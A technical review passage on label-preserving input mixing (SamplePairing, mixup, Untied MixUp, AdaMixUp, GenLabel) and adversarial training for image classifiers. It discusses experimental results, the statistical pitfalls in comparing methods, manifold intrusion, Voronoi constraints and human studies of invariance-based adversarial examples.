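Training on moved inputs requires choosing how far to move them, which is set by the distribution of λ, and in which epochs to move them. Both choices affect clean accuracy, which most experiments report as test error (100% minus clean accuracy).

### Averaging two pictures

The simplest rule moves every input halfway toward another input. *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification* (Inoue, 2018) introduced SamplePairing, which averages each training picture with a second, randomly chosen one and keeps the first picture's label. In DAT's terms, λ is always 0.5.

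With ten balanced classes, no network can get its training error on these averages below 45%. An average of a cat and a dog is labeled "cat" as often as "dog", and nothing in it shows which picture came first. The best possible network therefore gets half of the inter-class averages right and all of the intra-class ones, for an accuracy of 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. Inoue measured a training error of about 50% while pairing was on, and the error on held-out pictures was also high.

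Inoue's schedule turns pairing on and off. Random crops and flips stay on throughout. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it runs as follows:

1. Train for 100 epochs without pairing.
2. Alternate eight epochs with pairing and two without, until the training loss and accuracy are mostly stable.
3. Finish with pairing off.

For ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Inoue started pairing after a single epoch, then alternated 300,000 pictures with pairing and 100,000 without. Once pairing stops for good, accuracy rises quickly on training and held-out pictures alike. The final errors on held-out pictures were:

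| Dataset | Without SamplePairing | With SamplePairing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.22% | 6.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.5% | 27.9% |
| SVHN | 4.28% | 4.15% |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 26.21% | 21.02% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 33.51% | 29.01% |

The networks did better on new pictures, although their training error went up in every case, from 0.55% to 1.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.52% to 17.58% on the full ImageNet. Training also took longer. The gain was largest when data were scarce. With only 100 CIFAR-10 pictures per class, the error on new pictures fell from 43.1% to 31.0%. The CIFAR-10 network was small, with six convolutional layers, so there was more room for improvement than in the mixup experiments, where ordinary training gives an error of about 5.5%.

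The alternation in the second step mattered little. Pairing in 80% of the epochs was slightly better than pairing in all of them, and any share above half gave similar results. The final phase looks more important, since the held-out error stayed high as long as pairing was on. One would expect this from a network that has mostly seen half-and-half pictures and must then classify whole ones.

Inoue also tried giving each average both labels, weighted 0.5 each, and found no significant difference, as the equivalence between DAT and mixup predicts.

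The improvement depended on the choice of partner and was much smaller with partners from the same class. Restricting partners to other classes did not help either, which is some evidence against the inter-class variant of DAT, at least for halfway moves. The only restriction that matched unrestricted pairing was pairing animals with vehicles and vice versa. The gains also shrank when Inoue used pictures from outside the training set as partners. These pictures never come first in a pair, so the two orders are unbalanced, as they are with unlabelled partners.

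Random weights did worse than equal ones in Inoue's tests on CIFAR-10, but this is weaker evidence against random distances than it looks. Some runs drew the weights from Beta(0.2, 0.2). If those runs kept the first image's label, as SamplePairing normally does, they kept it even for the images that moved more than nine tenths of the way to their partner, which were about a third of the total. A fairer test would have used Beta(1.2, 0.2), the DAT policy that corresponds to mixup with α = 0.2.

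### Mixing the inputs but not the labels

In a similar test in the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and removed parts of mixup one at a time. In the version that mixes only inputs, λ is drawn from a uniform distribution and the blend gets the label of the picture with the larger weight. They ran each test at two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small.

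| Training method | Test error, weak weight decay | Test error, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Mixup | 4.24% | 4.68% |
| Inputs only, partners from all classes | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Inputs only, partners from the same class | 5.23% | 5.55% |
| Inputs only, with label smoothing | 4.98% | 5.06% |

With the better weight decay for each method, mixing only the inputs gives 5.17% error and ordinary training gives 5.18%, so moving the inputs alone brought essentially no gain. Mixup's error is almost one percentage point lower.

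This result may not count against DAT, even though DAT also trains on blends with hard labels. The test always uses the label of the nearer picture, which amounts to DAT with λ uniform between 0.5 and 1. It leaves out the moves past the midpoint, which make the target change gradually under the policy 2λ. Those moves have the most dubious labels, but they seem to be necessary for the gain in accuracy.

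Label smoothing, which takes a fixed share of the target from the true class and spreads it over all classes, recovers only a small part of the difference. It softens every label by the same amount, whether the blend is 95% cat or 55% cat.

The ablation does not include DAT with the policy 2λ. Perrault Archambault tested that scheme in the 1,000-epoch comparison with mixup on CIFAR-10, but gives the result only as plots. The error axes start at 3.93% for DAT and 3.42% for mixup. If these are the two networks' lowest errors, keeping the labels raised the error by about half a percentage point. The training-loss axes start at 0.59 and 0.61, which fits the claim that the two schemes have the same expected loss. The comparison used one network per method, so the size of the gap in test error is uncertain.

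### The experiments with Untied MixUp

Perrault Archambault's main experiments are much larger. They use the same type of network on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each run trains on 50,000 pictures for 200 epochs, and its result is the average error on 10,000 other pictures over the last ten epochs. Each reported setting was run 100 times, always with weight decay and conventional augmentation such as crops and flips.

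The experiments search through DAT policies but do not train with kept labels. For each policy, the program computes the matching Untied MixUp scheme and trains on its soft labels. The results therefore indicate which average targets work well, without the extra noise of DAT's hard labels. With the cross-entropy loss, the mean errors of the best policies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | Untied MixUp | p-value, Untied MixUp against mixup |
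|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.476% | 4.199% | 4.177% | 0.102 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.848% | 22.020% | 21.884% | below 0.001 |
| MNIST | 0.816% | 0.632% | 0.609% | below 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.060% | 4.585% | 4.570% | 0.054 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap in favour of Untied MixUp at least as large as the one observed if the two methods had the same mean error. At the usual threshold of 0.05, Untied MixUp beat mixup on CIFAR-100 and MNIST but not on the other two datasets. With the negative cosine loss, it had lower mean error on all four, with p-values of 0.001 or less. The largest reduction with that loss was on CIFAR-100, from 24.298% to 23.819%.

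Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training comes from mixup itself. Out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, mixup corrects about 128 errors and Untied MixUp about two more. On CIFAR-100, mixup corrects about 283 and Untied MixUp about 14 more. Crops and flips help much more than mixup does, cutting the CIFAR-10 error from 10.38% to 4.16% in a 400-epoch comparison in the thesis.

The earlier paper gives another reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 result. Archambault and colleagues tested the same two CIFAR-10 policies there, also with 100 runs each, and mixup had the lower error, 4.172% against 4.175%. On CIFAR-100, Untied MixUp had the lower error in both texts.

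#### What the confidence intervals measure

The thesis gives a 95% confidence interval for each mean, for example ±0.025 points for Untied MixUp on CIFAR-10. These intervals measure the uncertainty of the mean over 100 runs, as the 2019 paper states of its own intervals, although the thesis describes them as twice the standard deviation of the individual runs. In one experiment that the thesis describes in detail, the runs have a standard deviation of 0.138 points. Twice that is 0.276, about ten times the intervals in the tables. Dividing 0.276 by the square root of 100 gives 0.028, which is close to the reported intervals.

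Individual runs vary by far more than the gap between the two methods, which matters to anyone who plans to train a single network. If the errors are normally distributed, as Perrault Archambault assumes, one run of Untied MixUp beats one run of mixup about 55% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 65% on CIFAR-100. The intervals also cover only the randomness of training, not the uncertainty from testing on these particular 10,000 pictures.

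#### How the policies were selected

Perrault Archambault chose the policies by their error on the same pictures used for the reported errors. For mixup, the search covered ten values of α from 0.1 to 1.0, with 100 runs each. For Untied MixUp, the search typically started with a grid of 25 Beta policies, with 12 runs each. If the best policies lay at the edge of the grid, the search added another grid around them. Every policy that the first runs could not distinguish from the best then got 100 runs, and the lowest mean error went into the table.

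Picking the lowest of several noisy means makes the winner look better than it is. If ten policies were equally good on CIFAR-10, the lowest of their ten 100-run averages would still be about 0.02 points below the true mean, which is the whole gap between Untied MixUp and mixup on this dataset. The mixup figure has the same kind of bias, so the two biases partly cancel, but the searches differed in size and method. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 0.136 points, which selection is unlikely to explain. Choosing the policy on a separate validation set would have removed this bias.

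### What the best policies have in common

The winning policies for cross-entropy are close to plain mixup. The table compares them with Beta(2, 1), the DAT policy 2λ. The last column gives the average target for a blend of 80% cat and 20% dog.

| DAT policy | Where it won | Mean move toward partner | Moves past the midpoint | Target at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | Equivalent to mixup with α = 1 | 33% | 25% | 80% cat |
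| Beta(2.2, 0.9) | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 19% | 86% cat |
| Beta(1.4, 0.7) | CIFAR-100 | 33% | 27% | 73% cat |
| Beta(1.7, 0.8) | Fashion-MNIST | 32% | 25% | 78% cat |
| Beta(1.7, 1) | MNIST | 37% | 31% | 73% cat |

Perrault Archambault interprets the first and last winners as signs that standard mixup moves CIFAR-10 pictures slightly too far and MNIST pictures not far enough. The MNIST claim has statistical support, but the CIFAR-10 claim rests on the gap with a p-value of 0.102, so it is little more than a guess.

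The CIFAR-100 policy is more informative because it differs from Beta(2, 1) even though both move pictures exactly the same distance on average. About 25% of its moves cover less than a tenth of the way, compared with 19% under Beta(2, 1), and slightly more go past the midpoint. Its target is also softer, at 73% for a blend that is 80% cat.

However, the best policies found lie close to mixup partly because of where the search began. The search started near Beta(2, 1) and stopped once the best policies lay inside a grid, so it could not find a good policy far from mixup. It also required α > 1 and β ≤ 1.

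Other datasets need quite different distances. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got improvements with α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the networks underfit, meaning that they fit even the training data poorly. The corresponding DAT moves cover between 8% and 22% of the way on average, compared with a third for α = 1. The benefit on ImageNet also grew with longer training. Mixup with α = 0.2 lowered the error of one network, ResNet-50, from 23.5% to 23.3% over 90 epochs. Over 200 epochs, the error was 22.1% with mixup and 23.6% with ordinary training.

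SamplePairing moves ImageNet pictures much farther, halfway toward another picture, and still lowers the error. The epochs without pairing may make this possible. Inoue's baseline was also weaker, with an error of 33.5%, so the two results don't conflict directly.

A small network may lack the extra capacity needed to fit blended inputs. When Zhang and colleagues trained on recordings of spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 cut a larger network's test error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised a smaller network's from 10.3% to 11.3%.

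Moving inputs a long way helps when many training labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained for 200 epochs. Ordinary training had a final test error of 44.6%, because the network had memorised the random labels. Mixup with α = 32 had a final test error of 12.7%. At that setting nearly every blend is close to half and half, as in SamplePairing, so the network never trains on a whole image and its label is hard to memorise.

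### One λ per batch or one per example

The original mixup code and Perrault Archambault's version, which uses a separate λ for each example, have the same expected loss. They differ in how much the loss of a single batch varies.

When each example has its own λ, the values largely average out within a batch of 128, but a λ shared by the whole batch doesn't, however large the batch is. For ten balanced classes and uniform λ, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* that no network can have an expected mixup loss below 0.45. The minimum for a single batch depends on its λ values, and ranges from near 0 if every blend is almost a pure picture to about 0.62 if every blend is half and half. From batch to batch, this minimum has a standard deviation of about 0.17 with a shared λ and about 0.02 with separate values. The gradients are also noisier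 with a shared λ, for the same reason.

Sharing λ across a batch should matter more for DAT. Under the policy 2λ, one draw in four is below 0.5. If the whole batch shares that draw, every inter-class picture in it resembles its partner more than the original but keeps the original's label. One update in four would then train the network on mostly misleading labels, and later batches would have to correct this. With separate draws, about a quarter of the inter-class pictures in each batch would have misleading labels, and the other three quarters would outweigh them.

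For mixup, the final error hardly seems to depend on whether a batch shares one λ or uses separate values. Zhang and colleagues report 4.2% on CIFAR-10 with one λ per batch, and Perrault Archambault reports 4.199% for the same type of network with separate values. The loss curves in the thesis were smoother, but accuracy was not visibly better.

### Training for too long

A warm-up without mixing can speed up convergence, which is why Zhang and colleagues trained on unmixed recordings for the first five of 30 epochs in the speech experiment. The case for turning mixing off at the end comes mainly from Liu and colleagues, who found that long training with mixup can make a network worse.

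In runs of up to 1,600 epochs on CIFAR-10, without crops or flips, the test accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained with mixup began to fall after about 200 epochs, although their training loss was still going down. Ordinary training showed no such decline, and after about 400 epochs mixup no longer had the higher test accuracy. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with other networks. On the full SVHN dataset, ordinary training also got worse, so mixup may not be the only cause there.

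More data postpones the turning point, and so does augmentation. It came earlier when Liu and colleagues used only 30% of CIFAR-10. When they added crops and flips, it came much later, even with only 10% of the images, and they trained for up to 7,000 epochs. Common recipes with 200 epochs and conventional augmentation probably end before the decline begins. Perrault Archambault's mixup network, trained for 1,000 epochs on the full dataset with crops and flips, seems at some point to have reached an error well below the 4.2% that is typical after 200 epochs.

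#### Why accuracy declines

Liu and colleagues blame errors in the mixed labels. Mixup labels a blend of two pictures as if the true class probabilities changed in a straight line from one to the other. Wherever they don't, the label is wrong. The correct patterns have more influence early in training, but a network trained for long enough will learn the errors too.

They work this out for a much simpler model, a linear regression on fixed features that gradient descent trains with squared error. Along one direction in the space of parameters, the distance from the correct value after time t is

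(start − correct)·e^(−kt) + shift·(1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the speed of learning in that direction, and the shift is how far the wrong labels displace the final solution. The first term shrinks during training and the second grows. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, the correct value is 1 and the shift is 0.2. The parameter reaches 1 when e^(−kt) has fallen to one sixth and then continues toward 1.2, so stopping early would give a better model than training to the end.

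With a shift of −0.2, the same parameter would rise gradually to 0.8 and never overshoot, so a single direction does not always produce a U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues add up many directions and derive an upper bound on the test error. This bound first falls and then rises, but that does not prove that the error rises too. They also acknowledge that a regression model may not fully explain classification. *Over-training with Mixup* is still the usual reference for the effect, and *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) repeats its explanation.

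A small simulation gives the account some independent support. When Liu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5, where they expect the label errors to be largest, the test error began to rise earlier than when λ was drawn uniformly. Fixing λ farther from 0.5 delayed the rise.

These experiments used mixup rather than DAT, but a DAT scheme with the matching policy has the same expected loss and therefore the same displaced solution. If the explanation is right, DAT should also get worse in very long runs, and the hard labels add noise.

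#### Turning mixing off

Liu and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN by returning to ordinary training before the decline began. Switching too early lost some of the benefit of mixup, and switching too late left the network with errors it had already learned. They don't give a rule for choosing the epoch in advance, so in practice one would have to monitor accuracy on a validation set.

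After the switch, the gradient of the training loss dropped to zero almost immediately because the network already fitted the unmixed pictures. The later epochs therefore changed the network very little, much as if training had stopped. The final phase has a larger effect in SamplePairing, where accuracy climbs steeply once training no longer uses the halfway blends.

RegMixup, a variant of mixup, includes the unmixed pictures in every update by adding the ordinary loss on the original picture to the loss on the blend. Liu and colleagues found that this delayed but did not prevent the decline when the blends had a tenth of the weight of the originals. With twice the weight on the blends, the results were almost the same as for plain mixup.

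The best time to stop training also depends on the images the network will be used on. Liu and colleagues tested some of their over-trained networks on two newer CIFAR-10-style test sets, and accuracy fell with longer training, as it did on the standard test set. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy random noise, accuracy kept improving.

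## When does a moved input stop belonging to its original class?

DAT can put the label "cat" on a picture that is mostly dog, but such labels average out because dog pictures also move toward cats and keep the label "dog". The average is always a mixture of "cat" and "dog", so averaging doesn't help if the blend looks like neither. A method that searches for the hardest input near x, then trains on it with the label of x, can't rely on this averaging.

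Judging whether a moved input still belongs to its original class requires a standard that doesn't depend on the model. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a labelling oracle, which assigns every picture to a class or to none. In the paper's experiments, the oracle is a panel of people. When an input x is moved to z, its label is still true if the oracle puts z in the same class as x. The smallest change to x that makes the oracle choose another class is called ε*(x). A method that keeps the label for changes larger than ε*(x) may train on false labels.

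### Blends that land on another class

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, describe manifold intrusion, which happens when a blend of examples lands on the manifold, the set of all valid examples, such as all readable digits. They show a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 whose half-and-half blend looks like an 8. Mixup labels the blend half "1" and half "5", and DAT labels it "1" half the time and "5" half the time, but a real 8 that looks the same is labeled "8". A network can't give both answers for the same input, so it must fit some of its training data badly.

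*GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three training points on a line. The points at −1 and +1 belong to class A, and the point at 0 belongs to class B. When the point at −1 moves halfway toward +1, it lands on the class B point but keeps the label A.

The damage to the average target is easy to work out. Suppose every ordered pair is equally likely and λ follows the policy 2λ. At a position z between 0 and 1, moves between 0 and +1 arrive with total density 2 and have an average target of 1 − z for class B. Moves between −1 and +1 arrive with density 1, always with label A. The average target for class B is therefore

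2(1 − z) / 3

This is 67% right beside the B point, where it should be close to 100%. It falls to 50% at z = 1/4, so the region where B is the better answer extends only half as far as it would without the A-to-A moves. Mixup with uniform λ has the same average target, so mixing the labels doesn't solve the problem.

Sohn and colleagues fit a one-parameter classifier to these three points with squared error. Its margin, which measures how much room the class boundary leaves around the data, is 7/16 with ordinary mixup. Mixing only pairs from different classes restores the maximum of 1/2. The harm in this example comes from moves between examples of the same class, which are safe only if nothing from another class lies between the two examples.

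### How AdaMixUp and GenLabel respond

Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns how far to mix each pair. It adds two components to the classifier:

- A policy region generator takes a pair of examples and returns an interval, from which the program draws the weight on the first example.
- An intrusion discriminator learns to tell real examples from blends. The generator learns to choose intervals whose blends the discriminator can recognise as blends.

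The classifier trains on both the unmixed examples and the blends, which have mixed labels. The table gives test errors for six of the datasets and the average interval that the generator learned.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | AdaMixUp | Learned weight on first example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% | 0.497 to 0.507 |
| SVHN | 4.50% | 3.80% | 3.12% | 0.924 to 0.935 |
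| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% | 0.484 to 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the data | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% | 0.486 to 0.513 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% | 0.484 to 0.518 |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% | 0.493 to 0.497 |

AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all of these datasets, but it is less clear that avoiding intrusion was the reason. Without the discriminator, its error on CIFAR-10 rose only to 3.83%, still well below mixup's. The discriminator made a large difference on CIFAR-100, where the error rose to 24.75% without it. Guo and colleagues also suspect intrusion in cases where mixup did worse than ordinary training, as on MNIST. But Perrault Archambault found that mixup reduced the MNIST error with a larger network and a tuned α, so the dataset alone doesn't determine whether intrusion outweighs mixup's benefit.

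On every dataset except SVHN, the intervals AdaMixUp learned contain only blends that are almost exactly half and half, as in SamplePairing. These blends are the least like either original, so they are easy to tell from real pictures. AdaMixUp therefore avoids false labels by moving inputs to where real examples are unlikely, and it still needs mixed labels there. Its intervals don't show how far a picture of a cat can move before the label "cat" becomes false.

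Local Mixup, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022), deals with the same problem through locality. GenLabel leaves the blends where they are and replaces their labels. Before training the classifier, it estimates a probability density for each class, for example by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the examples of that class. The new label for a blend z gives class c the share

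p̂_c(z) / (p̂₁(z) + p̂₂(z) + … )

where p̂_c is the estimated density of class c. Suppose the blend of a 1 and a 5 has density 0.01 under each of those classes and 0.98 under class 8, with negligible density elsewhere. GenLabel then labels it 98% "8". With balanced classes and perfect density estimates, this is the true probability of each class given the blend.

Sohn and colleagues report that GenLabel improves accuracy across 109 low-dimensional datasets. Mixup can fail severely on such data. On one synthetic dataset of two circles, its accuracy was about 34 points below that of ordinary training. GenLabel is much harder to apply to images, because it needs a good density estimate over thousands of pixel values. Accurate densities for every class would already be enough to classify the images. The formula also divides out the overall density, so a blend that resembles none of the classes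 can still get a confident label if one class is less implausible than the others.

### Voronoi constraints

Sohn and colleagues also test for intrusion by checking whether the training example nearest to the blend belongs to a class other than the two being mixed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) base a training method on a similar idea in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*. They let an attacker move an input x to any point closer to x than to any training example of another class, and the moved input keeps the label of x.

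#### Why replace the norm ball?

The argument starts from the assumption that each class occupies a thin surface in a space with many more dimensions. A robust classifier should assign every point within ε of a class's surface to that class. Norm-ball training guarantees this only inside balls around the training examples, which may be far apart.

Let r be the smallest distance from any class surface to the ideal boundary, which runs midway between the classes. Suppose every point on a surface has a training example of its class within distance δ. A test point within ε of its surface then has a training example of its own class within ε + δ, while every other class is at least 2r − ε away. This gives two conditions on how densely the examples must cover the surfaces:

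- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is right if ε + δ is at most 2r − ε, or δ ≤ 2(r − ε).
- Balls of radius r around the training examples cover the test point if ε + δ is at most r, or δ ≤ r − ε.

The balls therefore need examples twice as close together. In one construction with two flat, parallel surfaces of dimension k, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls need more examples than nearest neighbours by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^(k/2). They also prove that, for a fixed training set, the share of the neighbourhood covered by small balls goes to zero as the number of extra dimensions grows. These results concern a learner that may behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks generalise somewhat beyond the balls, so the theory probably overstates the disadvantage in practice.

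#### The constraint and the algorithm

The Voronoi cell of x is the set of points that are at least as close to x as to any other training example. Training solves

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over z in the cell of x of L(θ, z, y) ]

This is the norm-ball objective with a different permitted region and no ε to choose. The region is larger for examples farther from other classes. The formal definition counts every other training example, but the implementation ignores those of the same class, since there is no reason to stop an example from moving toward them.

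With ordinary straight-line distance, the cell is convex and a program could project points back onto it, as PGD does with the norm ball. With ℓ∞ distance the cell may not be convex, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a shortcut:

1. For each x in the batch, find the ten nearest training examples in each other class. With ten classes, that makes 90 examples.
2. Start at x and propose a step that follows the gradient of the loss.
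3. If the new point would be closer to any of the 90 examples than to x, reject the step and stop. Otherwise accept it and propose another.
4. Train on the last accepted point with the label of x.

An attack that stops at the edge of the cell can't move along it toward points with higher loss, so it may miss the input with the highest loss in the cell. It also adds a nearest-neighbour search to the usual gradient steps.

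#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare their networks with the published models from Mądry and colleagues, which have the same architectures. They report robust accuracy at many values of ε and the average over the tested range.

On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the two models had nearly equal robust accuracy up to ε = 0.3, the value used to train the comparison model. At ε = 0.4, the Voronoi model kept 76.3% robust accuracy, while the comparison model fell to 2.6%. Average robust accuracy over the range of ε was 0.81 for the Voronoi model and 0.67 for the comparison model. Part of that gap comes from training the comparison model at the smaller ε. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a norm-ball model at ε = 0.4 for 150 epochs, its average rose to 0.76, although it lost some robustness below 0.3.

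On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 0.29. The Voronoi model was more robust to large changes but had lower clean accuracy, so the more flexible region brought no overall gain.

The attacks were FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps. Both depend on gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking. The MNIST advantage at 0.4 is large, but confirming it would require stronger attacks.

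### Where the cell ends on the line to a partner

The cell also limits how far an input can move toward a partner example x'. The midpoint between x and x' is equally far from both in any norm, so it lies on the boundary that x' sets. If λ is below 0.5, the moved input is closer to x' and has left the cell.

Another training example can set a tighter limit. Let w be an example of another class, and let t = 1 − λ be the fraction of the way that x moves. With straight-line distance, the moved input is at least as close to x as to w if

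2t·(x' − x)·(w − x) ≤ ‖w − x‖²

where the product of the two differences is the sum of the products of their entries. If that sum is positive, x can move at most

t = ‖w − x‖² / (2(x' − x)·(w − x))

For w = x', this gives 1/2, the midpoint between x and x'. Suppose instead that x = (0, 0), x' = (10, 0) and w = (4, 2). The squared distance from x to w is 20 and the product is 40, so t can be at most 20/80, or 1/4. At that point, (2.5, 0), the distances to x and w are both 2.5. Any λ below 0.75 would put the input closer to w than to x, even though at λ = 0.75 the input is still three times as far from x' as from x.

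Drawing λ between 0.5 and 1 is therefore not enough to keep a moved input in its cell. A program could compute the limit for each pair and draw λ above it, but the average target would then switch abruptly at the edge of each cell.

Every input in a Voronoi cell gets the label that a nearest-neighbour classifier would give it, so the label is no more reliable than pixel distance as a guide to class. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) measures robustness within both the cell and a norm ball, which also limits how far an input can move.

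### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used an exact search to measure how close training examples of different classes come to each other in ℓ∞ distance. Half the smallest distance is the largest radius at which no two norm balls around examples with different labels overlap.

| Dataset | Usual ε in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
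|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet, a subset of classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 examples: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. Yang and colleagues also excluded a few duplicates and noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet. Distances from test examples to training examples of other classes were slightly larger than those in the table.

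Yang and colleagues then prove that if all possible examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also robust at radius r. It only has to pick the class of the nearest possible example, because an input moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. The theorem requires this separation for all possible examples, but the measurements cover only finite datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare.

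At 8/255, then, training on kept labels never assigns two different labels to the same moved CIFAR-10 picture. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network fit the training labels well but generalised poorly, with about 93% robust accuracy on the training set and 43.5% on the test set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

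The same measurements give a cautious limit for moves toward a partner. On CIFAR-10, an input that changes by no more than 27/255 in any value stays at least as close to its original, in ℓ∞ distance, as to any training example of another class. Two unrelated pictures often differ by nearly the full brightness range in at least one value, so the input can move only about 11% of the way toward such a partner before it passes the limit. This means that λ, the weight on the original input, must be at least 0.89. When λ is drawn with density 2λ, about one move in five is that short. Longer moves may still be safe, but the separation between classes in the dataset no longer guarantees it.

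The limit also helps explain the Voronoi results. In ℓ∞ distance, every MNIST cell contains the norm ball of radius 0.3, so it makes sense that the two methods performed alike up to that radius. Every CIFAR-10 cell contains a ball more than three times as wide as the usual norm ball. Searching such a large region may be why clean accuracy fell, though Khoury and Hadfield-Menell didn't test this.

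However, separation between training examples doesn't guarantee that a changed picture keeps its true label, because it can look like another class without being close to any example of that class in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, within the 27/255 limit, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that even at 8/255, some attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels.

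Whether a moved input still belongs to its original class depends as much on the direction of the move as on its distance. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered photographs of a goldfinch that are equally far from the original in the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line distance. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other adds barely noticeable random noise. A cat image moved 11% of the way toward a dog image probably still looks like a cat, though an attacker who chose the change to each pixel separately might do more damage with the same maximum change.

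### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing the input's true class. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true class changes but the model still gives its original answer, which is now wrong. Training that keeps the original labels can cause this error, because it rewards the model for giving the original answer wherever the input is moved.

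Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't require the network to use everything that distinguishes the classes. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers with norm-ball robustness can be more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones.

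#### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Their ℓ∞ attack moves a digit toward an example of another class:

1. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training examples of a chosen other class, by amounts that should leave their labels true.
2. Pick the altered example closest to the original digit x.
3. Move each pixel of x toward that example, but by no more than ε.

This attack doesn't use a model. It resembles a DAT move, except that DAT moves every pixel the same fraction of the way to its target. Here, a pixel that differs from its target by 0.3 can reach it, while one that differs by 1 moves only part of the way.

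Forty people labelled the modified digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor, within the same limits.

| Method | Largest change per pixel | Digits that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
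| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

A different attack was designed to change as few pixels as possible, each by any amount. It succeeded on 55% of digits, with a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784.

The results at a distance of 0.3 are the strongest evidence against keeping an input's original label after moving it. People saw a different digit in about a fifth of the automatically changed images, even though 0.3 is standard for MNIST and below the 0.369 limit from Yang and colleagues' measurements. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset lacks many shapes that people would still recognise, and its classes look farther apart than they really are.

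#### What the models answered

An undefended network gave the same label as people on 33% of the digits that had changed class at ε = 0.3, and a network trained with PGD at that ε did so on none of them. These figures come from only a few images, because most attacks had failed. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of ε, larger values again led to less agreement with people.

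They also tested a certified model, which is mathematically proven to give the original label to at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is often wrong for the changed image. On the 100 automated examples at that distance, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

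This makes the Voronoi model's 76.3% accuracy at ε = 0.4 harder to interpret, because that test also treated the original label as correct. FGSM and its iterated version aren't designed to turn one digit into another, so most of the images in that test may well have kept their class. But a model that gives the original label throughout such a large region would be wrong on many images like the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the Voronoi model.

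A toy problem shows how a network can score well yet keep its original answer after an input's true class has changed. Suppose one feature, equal to +1/2 or −1/2, determines the true class. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but its sign nearly always matches the first feature's in a tidy dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores almost perfectly on that dataset, and its predictions stay the same under any change up to 0.99. However, a change slightly above 1/2 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's prediction. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but doesn't make a digit an 8.

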